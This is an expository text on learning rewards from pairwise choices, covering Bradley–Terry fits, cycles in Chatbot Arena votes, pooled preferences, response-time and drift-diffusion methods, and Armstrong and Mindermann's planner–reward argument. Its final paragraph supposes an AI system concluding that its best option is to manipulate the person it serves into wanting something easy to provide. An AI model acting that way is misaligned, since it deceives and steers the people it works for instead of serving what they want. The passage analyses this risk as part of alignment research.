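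The table shows how much the mix of questions can affect the fitted reward for the reader who picks one option 73% of the time in every pair. It lists A's fitted reward minus C's for different mixes, with the reader's behaviour unchanged.

| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | Fitted gap between A and C |
|---|---|
| None | 1.99 |
| Equal | 1.36 |
| Ten times as many | 1.05 |

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted rewards predict choice rates of 66%, 66% and 80%, but the reader's actual rate is 73% for every pair. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards can produce those actual rates, so none of the three fitted reward differences is the true one.

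The order of the rewards can be wrong as well as their size. In an example from Xing, the deliberative rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but the chooser pays more attention to some pairs than to others. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. In every pair, most choices agree with the order A, B, C. The loop sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε rather than zero, so no rewards fit exactly.

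To find the best fit when the investigator asks about each pair equally often, set C's reward to zero and write x for A's and y for B's. Near an even split, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, so matching the predicted picks to the actual picks reduces to two linear equations:

- for A, (ε − (x − y)) + (ε − x) = 0, or 2x − y = 2ε
- for B, −(ε − (x − y)) + (5ε − y) = 0, or 2y − x = 4ε

The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, which puts B above A.

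This also happens when ε is as large as 0.4. The chooser then picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The exact fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11, so it wrongly predicts that the chooser will usually pick B over A. The fit only has to match each option's total number of picks. Averaged over its two comparisons, A is picked 60% of the time and B 64%, because B beats C so often that its average is higher despite usually losing to A.

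*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) restates a general version of this result. With unlimited data, the fitted reward ranks options by their average win rate against the rivals in the dataset, known in voting theory as the Borda count. Changing the mix of rivals can therefore change which option ranks first. In Xing's example with small ε, A ranks first once the investigator compares A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

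Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, are less worried about reversals. They point out that most datasets have at most one label for each pair of answers. In that case the fit in effect ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, and an answer that beats every other gets the highest reward. When a pair has several labels, they suggest replacing them with the majority verdict before fitting. This would restore the order A, B, C in Xing's example, but it discards the choice rates, which are the only evidence in the data about the size of each preference. And when a pair has only one label, the "majority" is one person's answer on one occasion.

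### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score, and Xing tested whether the votes justify this. Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, leaving 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. These comparisons contain 43 independent loops.

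Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that differences between scores can match and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. Sampling error alone produces some remainder, because the errors don't cancel around loops. To estimate how much, Xing fitted the Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets with the same number of votes on each pair as the original. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% or more in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

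The votes are therefore evidence against a single Bradley–Terry score per model, but the misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and a vote can carry at most one bit. Xing estimates that the loss would fall to 0.0013 bits with unlimited votes. For an evenly matched pair, that is equivalent to an error of about two percentage points in the choice probability.

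The result also depends somewhat on how one treats the data. It holds if the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200 instead of 100. But ties were 31% of all votes, and counting each one as half a win for both models raises the p-value to 0.06. Doing this and also including sparsely compared pairs makes the excess insignificant. Xing acknowledges that the votes come from many people judging many prompts, and that pooling them could produce the cycles even if each person had consistent rewards.

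In a larger study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. As they suspected, closely related models behaved like the two bicycles that differ only in their bells. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predict. The ratio was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

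This pattern doesn't fit well with an explanation based on attention, which Bakshi and colleagues say should make hard-to-distinguish models look more evenly matched. It fits better with correlated noise, as with the two buses. Two versions of a model share most of their quirks, so the few remaining differences decide the vote. If so, each model could still have one underlying value, and the mistake would be to assume that comparisons are equally noisy for every pair. But Bakshi and colleagues could not rule out that differences between voters cause the pattern.

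Correcting for the misfit moved the average model by only 2.2 Elo points and barely changed the leaderboard's order, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The misfit matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate that rate to within three percentage points, whereas votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 percentage points no matter how many there were.

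Researchers can also add a cyclic part to the model alongside the scores, as in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). On the Arena votes, though, Bakshi and colleagues found that flexible models that allow cycles barely improved predictions of new votes.

### A good fit without a reward

Passing the loop test is weaker evidence than it looks, because data can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly when nobody has compared anything. Pukdee and colleagues consider a dataset made by drawing each winner from one source and each loser from another, independently. Let p₊ and p₋ be the probabilities with which the two sources produce an answer. A appears as the winner and B as the loser with probability p₊(A)p₋(B), and the other way round with probability p₊(B)p₋(A). The log-odds of A over B are therefore

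log(p₊(A)/p₋(A)) − log(p₊(B)/p₋(B))

This is a difference between two scores, one per answer, so every loop sums to zero and the fit returns log(p₊/p₋) as the reward.

We can build such a dataset from the policy that someone made by rolling dice. We draw the winning answers from that policy, which gives A 10%, B 60% and C 30%, and the losing answers from the earlier reference model, which gives A 20%, B 30% and C 50%. We discard any pair in which the two answers are the same. B then beats A 80% of the time, B beats C 77% and C beats A 55%. The log-odds around the loop sum to exactly zero, and the fitted rewards match the dice policy's earlier implicit rewards, which are −0.69 for A, 0.69 for B and −0.51 for C, up to a constant.

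Developers do something similar when they take answers from a strong model as winners and answers from a weak model as losers. The resulting reward may be useful for training, but it doesn't represent anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that any choice probabilities fitting the Bradley–Terry model could have come from two independent sources. So an investigator can't tell from the choice rates alone whether a chooser with a reward produced them, and has to know how the dataset was made.

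Fitted scores can also look orderly when the data contain almost no order. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, stress that a ranking can always be fitted to connected comparisons, even if the votes reflect no common preference. Their test checks whether the scores explain more of the results than they would if a coin flip decided each comparison. In one example, five objects are compared 16 times in total, and the scores explain 86% of the variation. Only 28 of the 65,536 possible sets of results do as well. In another, the same pairs are compared equally often, but the results mostly form cycles. Least-squares fitting still ranks C first and A last, but the scores explain 6% of the variation, and 90% of all possible sets of results do at least as well.

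This complements the loop test, which assumes that scores fit and looks for evidence against that assumption. With little data, votes can easily pass the loop test but do no better than coin flips, and the investigator then learns very little about any reward.

### Pooling people with different rewards

Most reward models combine choices from many people, and these combined choices can be inconsistent even when each person is consistent. Xiao and colleagues recount the standard example, Condorcet's paradox. A third of the group ranks three answers A, B, C, a third ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each log-odds is log 2, so the loop sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.1. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, as if the choices came from someone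 with no preference among them, although everyone in the group has one.

Pooling can distort the rewards in ways that can't be detected from the loops. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of people who read summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.013 |
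| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, the group as a whole prefers medium to short 50.3% of the time, medium to long 50.3% and short to long 50%. These rates satisfy the loop condition exactly, so the pooled data look like the choices of one person who is almost indifferent to length, even though two-thirds of the group care about it a great deal. The pooled fit also ranks medium first, although medium has the lowest average reward. The logistic curve flattens out as reward differences grow, so a preference three times as strong has much less than three times the influence on the pooled rates. Someone of type 1 prefers long to medium by 3 and picks it 95% of the time, while someone of type 3 prefers medium to long by only 1 but still picks it 73% of the time.

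*PEBS* (2026) makes the same point about reward models in general, that pooling fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual. The pooled reward needn't even be the average of people's rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover even the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices. For example, two groups could produce the same anonymous votes, with A picked over B 55% of the time. In the first group, everyone slightly prefers A, with a reward gap of 0.2. In the second, three-quarters of the members pick A 73% of the time and the other quarter pick it only 2% of the time, so the average gap is 0.2 in favour of B.

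Recording who made each choice helps a lot. Shirali and colleagues show that even pairs of choices known to come from the same person are enough to improve on the pooled fit. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in a group. To do that, investigators need rankings of three or more answers.

Studying a single AI model avoids pooling data across people, but the data may still be pooled across prompts. Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge answers from other models, two or three at a time. Adding a near-copy of an answer took votes mainly from the answer it resembled, as with the red and blue buses, and raised the log-odds of the unrelated answer over the original by 0.10. When they compared choices only within the same prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, which could easily be due to chance, although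 two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Some of the apparent departure from fixed rewards may therefore have come from combining prompts on which the answers differed in quality.

### How a reward model can hide disagreement

A reward model turns each answer into a list of features, called an embedding, and scores it from those features, so answers with the same features must get the same reward. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split the excess penalty of a model fitted to pooled preferences into two parts. The excess penalty is the amount by which the model's penalty exceeds the lowest that any prediction could achieve. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different answers as the same. The second, the agreement cost, comes from choices that no single reward can reproduce, even after the embedding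 has merged some of the answers.

Their example uses the two-thirds cycle. Suppose an embedding has one feature, which has the same value for A and C. Averaging over answers with the same feature value makes every choice rate 50%, so the cycle disappears and equal rewards fit the averaged rates perfectly. All of the excess penalty is then embedding loss. Adding a second feature that separates all three answers removes the embedding loss, but it also restores the cycle, with its loop sum of 3 log 2, and the same penalty becomes agreement cost. The total is 0.057 per comparison in both cases, counting only comparisons between different answers.

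Dong and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adding features decreases a lower bound on the embedding loss and increases one on the agreement cost. They measured both on artificial data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. If a richer embedding keeps all the distinctions of a poorer one, it can reproduce the same rewards, so its best possible total can't be higher. Any increase in the total must then come from restrictions on the rewards or from imperfect fitting and estimation.

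The loop test can miss cycles if its categories are too coarse. Votes grouped by chatbot may show almost no cycles while votes grouped by individual answer show many. An investigator who finds that one reward fits well should therefore repeat the test with finer categories and, where possible, separately for each person.

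## Using response times when the form of the noise is unknown

When the log-odds around a loop don't sum to zero, the chooser may lack a single reward, or the noise may not be logistic. Without some assumption about noise, an investigator can't even infer from choices alone which of two options the chooser values more on average.

Suppose A is worth 1 more than B on 60% of occasions and 3 less on the other 40%. A chooser who takes whichever is worth more at the time picks A 60% of the time, even though A is worth 0.6 less than B on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6). The logistic and normal rules exclude such cases because they assume symmetric noise, which guarantees that the chooser more often picks the option with the higher average.

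*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the general version of this problem. A choice rate shows only how often the difference in value is above zero. Making the differences on one side of zero larger leaves the choice rate unchanged but can change the sign of the average. Someone who picks A 99% of the time could therefore value B more on average, if A is worth 1 more on those occasions and B is worth 100 more on the rest.

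Lopsided noise can arise naturally. An earlier version of the paper, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), describes a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. An amount m is worth m^α to the chooser, where α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 with the chooser's mood. The chooser gambles only when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. But the gamble is worth so much when α is high that its average value exceeds that of the sure payment by about 0.05.

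### Whether the average is what matters

The lottery example also raises a doubt about averaging over moods. Choices within a single mood don't determine a unit of value, so the investigator has to pick one. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors in effect set the value of the sure payment to 1 in every mood. If we instead set the value of winning 20 to 1 in every mood, the person makes the same choices, but the sure payment now has the higher average, again by about 0.05. An average over moods therefore means little unless we can compare the strength of a preference in one mood with its strength in another.

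Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the average because they define noise as averaging zero, so the average difference equals the underlying difference in utility. They see no obvious reason in revealed preference theory to use another summary. Using the median instead would rank A above B whenever the chooser picks A more than half the time, so choice rates would be enough and the impossibility would no longer hold.

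Whether the average or the median is better depends on the source of the variation. If the chooser's tastes change from day to day, and someone has to pick one option for all those days, the average reflects the total benefit. The median does not reflect that B matters three times as much on its good days. If the variation comes from misjudging a fixed value, the average is right only if the mistakes cancel out. The median might better describe a rater who usually judges an answer correctly but occasionally overreacts to a single phrase. For a group of people, the average corresponds to the total benefit and the median to the majority's preference.

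### What the speed of an answer adds

People usually answer faster when one option is much better than the other. Psychologists have found this both when people judge which of two numbers is larger and when they choose between colours. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues build it into the random utility model by assuming that response time falls as the difference in value on that occasion grows, whichever option has the higher value. They don't assume a particular curve for this relationship. The assumption also makes possible the missing comparison between moods, because it treats equally fast answers as signs of equally strong preferences.

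Their test counts how many times the chooser has picked each option within a given time. Write P(A) for the probability of picking A, and F_A(t) for the share of those picks that take no longer than t. A has at least as high an average value as B if

P(A)F_A(t) ≥ P(B)F_B(t) for every time t

To see why, consider all the answers that arrive within t. They come from occasions when the difference D, the value of A minus the value of B, was at least some size v in either direction. The condition therefore means that differences above v are at least as common as differences below −v. This holds for every v, and the average difference is

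E[D] = ∫ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv, with v running from zero to infinity

No part of this integral is negative, so neither is the average. The investigator never needs to know which v corresponds to which t.

In the opening example, suppose the chooser takes a third of a second when B is worth 3 more and a full second when A is worth 1 more. After half a second, 100 comparisons have produced 40 picks of B and none of A, so the test does not favour A. After a full second, A leads by 60 to 40, so the test does not favour B either. The test is therefore inconclusive, whereas choice rates alone would have favoured the wrong option.

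Although the test is cautious, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that unlimited data from any symmetric model of this kind will pass it in favour of the better option. For the usual bell-shaped noise, this remains true if distractions lengthen some answers at random, provided the distractions are unrelated to the size of the difference. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, report that slightly more than 60% of the choices in an experiment with snacks reveal a preference by this test. They also describe later work that applied the test to apparently cyclic choices. A sizable fraction of those cycles passed at every step, so random noise of any shape around a single reward could not explain them.

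The test requires the same link between value and speed for both options. If a rater reads answer A first and picks it without finishing B, picks of A will be fast for a reason unrelated to the strength of the preference. Randomising the order spreads this advantage evenly. Investigators can also partly check the assumption that answers get faster as the difference in utility grows. *Response Time and Utility* (2016) derives conditions that choices and times must meet for some set of utilities to fit this assumption. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose fastest between A and C, because that pair has the largest difference in utility.

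Response times may help to correct a known bias. In an experiment on Covid vaccination, 34.2% of people chose to remain unvaccinated when that was the default, 30.3% when vaccination was the default, and 33.5% when there was no default. Benkert and colleagues tried to predict the last figure from the first two groups, assuming that someone with no preference would take equally long to accept either default. People who accept a default faster than this presumably want it. Only one cut-off time gives the same share of genuine refusers in both groups, and that share is 33.8%. Averaging the two groups gives 32.3%. However, with roughly 200 people in each group, the standard error of each share is about three percentage points, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. When Benkert and colleagues resampled the data, their method was the closest of three in 55% of the samples. An investigator could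 try the same approach on raters who favour whichever answer comes first.

### Ranking two options through a third

If the noise is symmetric, choice rates alone show which of two options has the higher average value, and response times can then rank options that the chooser has never compared. Suppose someone usually prefers both A and B to C. These choices don't show whether A is better than B, but if the person picks A over C quickly and B over C slowly, A is probably further ahead of C and so better than B.

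The published version of *Time Will Tell* makes "quickly" precise. If the person compares A with C and B with C 100 times each, the investigator should compare the 50th-fastest pick of A with the 50th-fastest pick of B. Suppose these take two seconds and three seconds. On half of all occasions, A's lead over C was large enough for the person to pick A within two seconds, so two seconds is the response time for A's median lead. If the noise is symmetric, the median lead equals the average lead. B's average lead then corresponds to three seconds, so it is smaller than A's.

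If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, the method predicts how often the person will pick A over B. The prediction is the share of comparisons between A and C in which the person picked A within three seconds. In those comparisons, A's lead over C exceeded B's average lead over C, and under this assumption this happens exactly as often as the person picks A over B.

The snack experiment in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) provides a test. For each of 31 people, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ranked 17 snacks using only the person's choices between each snack and a reference snack, along with the response times, and then predicted the person's other choices. According to Benkert and colleagues, about 80% of the predictions were correct, compared with about 74% for a conventional logistic model. Many of these predictions didn't need response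 times, because the person had chosen one snack over the reference and the reference over the other snack. Where the ranking depended on response times alone, about 65% of the predictions were correct.

Accuracy rose towards 100% as Benkert and colleagues restricted the predictions to pairs with larger gaps between the two times. They take this as a sign that the link between value and speed varies from pair to pair, so that only large gaps are reliable. Sampling error would also produce this pattern, because it is more likely to reverse a small gap than a large one.

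Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, applied the method to two existing experiments with lotteries. In the first, 60 people each made 960 choices, and in the second, 30 people each made 200. The method predicted 76% of new choices correctly in the first experiment and 72% in the second, while the standard economic models predicted at most 60% and 59%. Response times may not account for all of this gain, because the standard models summarise each person's attitude to risk with one or two numbers, while the new method can rank the lotteries in any order. When they predicted exact choice rates, which requires the stronger assumption about noise, a standard model did better than the new method in each experiment, though it was a different one each time.

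All of these methods need many repetitions of the same question, but a typical dataset of chatbot comparisons has only one answer per question. To learn from single answers, researchers have to assume more about how people decide. These extra assumptions need not reduce accuracy. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani note that Clithero's own analysis of the snack data, which used a specific model of the decision process, predicted choice rates with an average error of 21 percentage points, compared with 24 for the method that assumes less.

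### The drift-diffusion model

Clithero used a version of the drift-diffusion model, in which a chooser accumulates evidence until it reaches one of two barriers. The evidence starts at zero. In each short interval dt, it changes by μ dt plus a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt. The chooser picks A if the evidence reaches the barrier at a first, and B if it reaches the one at −a first. The drift μ is the difference in reward between A and B. A larger a represents more caution, because the chooser waits for more evidence.

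The choice probability follows from a quantity that stays constant on average. If W is the evidence so far, the drift lowers the average of e^(−2μW) in each short interval by exactly as much as the noise raises it. The average therefore keeps its starting value of 1. When the chooser stops, W is a with probability P and −a otherwise, so

P e^(−2aμ) + (1 − P)e^(2aμ) = 1

Solving for P gives

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2aμ))

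This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an inverse temperature of 2a, so more cautious choosers are more consistent. The mean decision time is just as easy to find. Evidence grows by μ per unit of time on average, so its average final value is μ times the mean decision time. That final value is also aP − a(1 − P), which equals a tanh(aμ), where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Hence

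mean decision time = (a/μ) tanh(aμ)

If the rewards are equal, the mean decision time is a².

Two choosers can now have the same choice rate for different reasons.

| | Hasty chooser | Careful chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Reward difference μ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Barrier a | 0.5 | 2 |
| Picks A over B | 73% | 73% |
| Mean decision time | 0.23 | 3.70 |

The hasty chooser has a strong preference but decides on little evidence, while the careful chooser has a weak preference and takes sixteen times as long. Their choices alone cannot distinguish them, but their choices and decision times together can. If each pick of A scores 1 and each pick of B scores −1, the average score is 0.46 for both choosers. Dividing it by the mean time gives μ/a, which is 2 for the hasty chooser and 0.125 for the careful one. The log-odds of choosing A are 1 for both and equal 2aμ, so aμ is 0.5. Multiplying μ/a by aμ gives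 μ², which is 1 for the hasty chooser and 0.0625 for the careful one. Taking square roots gives the reward differences, 1 and 0.25.

This helps determine whether Ann or Ben has the stronger preference, but it assumes that their evidence is equally noisy. Doubling a chooser's noise, reward difference and barrier together leaves their choices and response times unchanged. The model therefore measures reward only relative to noise, and a distracted person with a strong preference may look like an attentive person with a weak one.

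Reading time causes a more practical problem. Suppose both choosers need 2 units of time to read the options before they start to decide, and the investigator overlooks this. The hasty chooser's time becomes 2.23, and the inferred reward difference falls from 1 to 0.32. The careful chooser's time becomes 5.70, and the inferred difference falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The hasty chooser's preference is four times as strong as the careful chooser's, but it now looks only 1.6 times as strong. Researchers often subtract a constant delay when people choose between pictures. A constant is harder to justify for chatbot answers, because two answers may take minutes to read and a second to judge, and longer texts take longer to read.

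The basic model also predicts that, for a given pair of options, mistaken choices take as long as correct ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that mistakes are often slower, at least in tasks with a right answer. In hard tasks, though, they are often faster. Psychologists account for slow mistakes by letting the barriers move closer together over time, and for fast ones by letting the evidence start at a random point.

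### Learning a reward from choices and times

Response times are most useful for large reward differences, where choices reveal little. If a is 1, a chooser picks the worse option about once in 400 comparisons when the reward difference is 3, and about once in 160,000 when it is 6. Telling these cases apart by counting mistakes would take at least hundreds of comparisons. But the mean decision time falls from 0.33 to 0.17, and a few dozen comparisons would probably be enough to detect that.

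*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) turned this into a method for training reward models. If a is 1, the reward difference is the average score divided by the mean time. One could therefore train a network to estimate the mean time t for each pair of options, then fit the reward difference r by minimising the average of (Y − r t)², where Y is the score for each choice. But any error in t carries over to r, so an estimate of t that is 10% too low makes r about 11% too high.

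Their solution begins with a rough estimate r₀ of the reward difference, perhaps from choices alone, and minimises the average of

(Y − (T − t)r₀ − r t)²

where T is the observed time. If the true mean time is t* and the true reward difference is r*, the best r is

r = r* + (t* − t)(r* − r₀)/t

The error in r is now roughly the product of the errors in t and r₀. If t is about 10% too low and r₀ is 20% too low, r is only about 2% too high. Statisticians call this property orthogonality. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of estimates from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly.

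They tested the method on artificial rewards and on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that people had compared. It recovered rewards more accurately than using choices alone and led to better decisions about new pairs. But even in the Pick-a-Pic test, they treated an existing scoring model as the true reward and simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. The results show how much response times would help if people decided as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but not whether raters decide that way.

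*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) provides evidence from people. Its method also applies to other models of decision-making, because it requires only a formula for the ratio of the average score to the mean response time. For each comparison, the method calculates the penalty T g²/2 − Y g, where T is the response time, Y is the score, and g is the ratio that a candidate reward predicts. The average penalty is lowest when g equals the true ratio.

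The researchers applied the method to an experiment in which people chose between a smaller amount of money sooner and a larger amount later. They fitted a model to 100 choices by each person and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Adding response times improved the predictions and made people appear more patient than their choices alone had suggested. About 95% of the response times fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, so the model probably overestimated how much they would vary. Amounts and dates are quick to read, so this experiment avoids the main difficulty with chatbot answers.

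*ResponseRank* takes a more cautious approach because response times depend on many things besides preference. It compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater in one session, and uses only their order. If a rater takes 1.2 seconds to prefer one answer and 2.3 seconds to prefer another, training favours a larger reward gap for the first pair. The method ranks the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest, uses each reward gap as a score, and adds an imaginary comparison with a score of zero that should rank last. If a group contains only one comparison, the probability of the correct ranking is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), so the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

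In simulations with artificial raters who worked at different speeds, the method matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so it came from the times. But the times were again simulated, and the test on language models used agreement between raters instead of speed. Grouping comparisons by text length as well as by rater removes more of the irrelevant variation but leaves fewer comparisons in each group, and with one comparison per group the times have no effect.

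### When raters differ

Some people answer every question faster than others. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each response time by the time the same person takes to answer a simple question, such as one about age or income. This corrects for a general difference in speed, but not for someone who is quick with simple questions and careful with difficult ones.

If raters differ in their preferences but not in their caution, response times can distinguish groups whose anonymous votes look the same. In both of the groups described earlier, 55% of votes favour A, but in one of them a quarter of the members prefer B so strongly that B has the higher average reward. This quarter casts more than half of that group's votes for B, and if all the raters have a barrier of 0.5, its members decide in about half the time the others take. In the other group, everyone slightly prefers A, so there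 would be no such cluster of quick votes for B.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times are enough to recover the average reward difference, even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once. Their method gives fast votes more weight to compensate for how the logistic curve flattens strong preferences. In simulations and on the data on choices between money now and money later, it did about as well as a method that was given the barrier in advance, while the error from choices alone stopped shrinking as the data grew. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that choices alone are not always enough for a model to infer a new rater's reward from a few examples in the prompt, but that adding response times removes this obstacle if the barrier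 is known.

Assuming a common barrier is demanding, because a hasty rater with a weak preference looks like a careful rater with a strong one. Echenique and colleagues also estimate the barrier mainly from the fastest answers, many of which, in real data, may come from people who clicked without reading. They note that standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, so nobody can use existing data to check how serious these problems are.

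Even accurate response times may measure how easy a mistake is to notice rather than how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum's example of the typo and the dangerous medical advice raised this problem for choice rates. Response times make it worse, because the agent could reject the medical error just as consistently as the typo but much more slowly.

None of these methods carries over directly to AI models. A language model that immediately answers "A" or "B" does the same amount of computation for all comparisons of equal length, however close the choice is. A model that reasons in writing first may write more when the choice is close, but an investigator would have to establish this before using the length of its reasoning in place of response time.

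## Separating what the chooser wants from errors of attention, belief and planning

Enough noisy comparisons will usually reveal a reward, but collecting more of them doesn't correct a systematic error. Suppose a reader would, on reflection, value an accurate answer one unit more than a polished one, but polish always makes an answer seem two units better than it is. Under a logistic choice model, the reader then picks the polished answer 73% of the time. An investigator who collects ten comparisons learns little, but one who collects ten thousand will wrongly become almost certain that the polished answer has the higher reward.

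To correct the error, the investigator needs to know how this reader turns rewards into choices. But the evidence about the reader's mistakes and the evidence about the reward come from the same choices.

### Any reward fits some planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behaviour as the result of applying a planner to a reward. A planner p is a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An investigator who knows the policy looks for a planner and a reward such that p(R) = π.

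Every reward passes this test with a suitable planner. For any R, we can choose a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π. Watching the commuter in more environments helped settle the ambiguities described earlier, but it can't settle this one, because π already covers every situation the commuter could face.

Three extreme pairs show how different the explanations can be. The table applies them to a commuter who always walks through the park.

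| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The commuter wants nothing and walks through the park anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | The commuter wants to do exactly this and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | The commuter wants to do anything but this and always fails |

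All three pairs predict the commuter's behaviour perfectly. The greedy pair's reward is defined from the policy so that the policy is optimal for it, which can be done for any policy. A language model's implicit reward is defined in the same way.

An assistant acting on the commuter's behalf can't rule out large regret by being cautious either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the commuter's behaviour makes the assistant's regret at least half the worst possible regret.

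### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't work for separating an agent's reward from its planning. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both (Kolmogorov complexity).

The argument starts from any pair that fits the behaviour. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the three extreme pairs. For example, the greedy reward needs only "give 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise". If these instructions have total length c, each extreme pair is at most c longer than the simplest pair that fits.

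A similar trick turns any sensible explanation into one with the opposite rewards. Suppose the sensible explanation is that the commuter enjoys the park but sometimes misjudges the weather. We can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer, so favouring simpler explanations barely helps us distinguish what the commuter wants from its opposite.

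It is less clear that the extreme pairs are simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair has to specify every bias and its strength, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about which choices are irrational, so the behaviour doesn't determine these details. They conjecture that the sensible pair is therefore more complex, but this could be false. The shortest description of the commuter's behaviour might be one that specifies the sensible planner and reward. The indifferent planner would then have to contain both, making it about as complex as the sensible pair. In that case, simplicity would not be a reason to reject the sensible pair, but it would not be enough to identify it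 either.

The argument also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-symbol command for the sensible pair, that pair would be the simplest. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which the basic instructions they use are short. This seems fair, since a language with the right answer built in already contains the knowledge the investigator lacks. But a language designed around human psychology might still favour sensible explanations.

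Changing the measure of complexity doesn't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the extreme pairs nearly as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three extreme pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

### Assumptions, known goals and a look inside

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. For example, we might assume that people usually pick the better option when the choice is simple and they can see everything relevant. This excludes the anti-greedy planner. If we also assume that consistent choices in such cases reflect a preference, we exclude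 the indifferent planner. Excluding the greedy planner requires a different assumption, that some features of a choice don't matter to the chooser. Without it, someone who always picks the job candidate whose file is on top might simply value picking the top file.

These assumptions are modest, but they can be hard to apply. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, we could say that the advertisement revealed a desire or that it overrode the person's judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difference matters for an AI system that can influence the person it serves. If the system assigns even a small probability to the view that people want whatever it has manipulated them into choosing, it may estimate that its best option is to manipulate them into choosing something very easy to provide.

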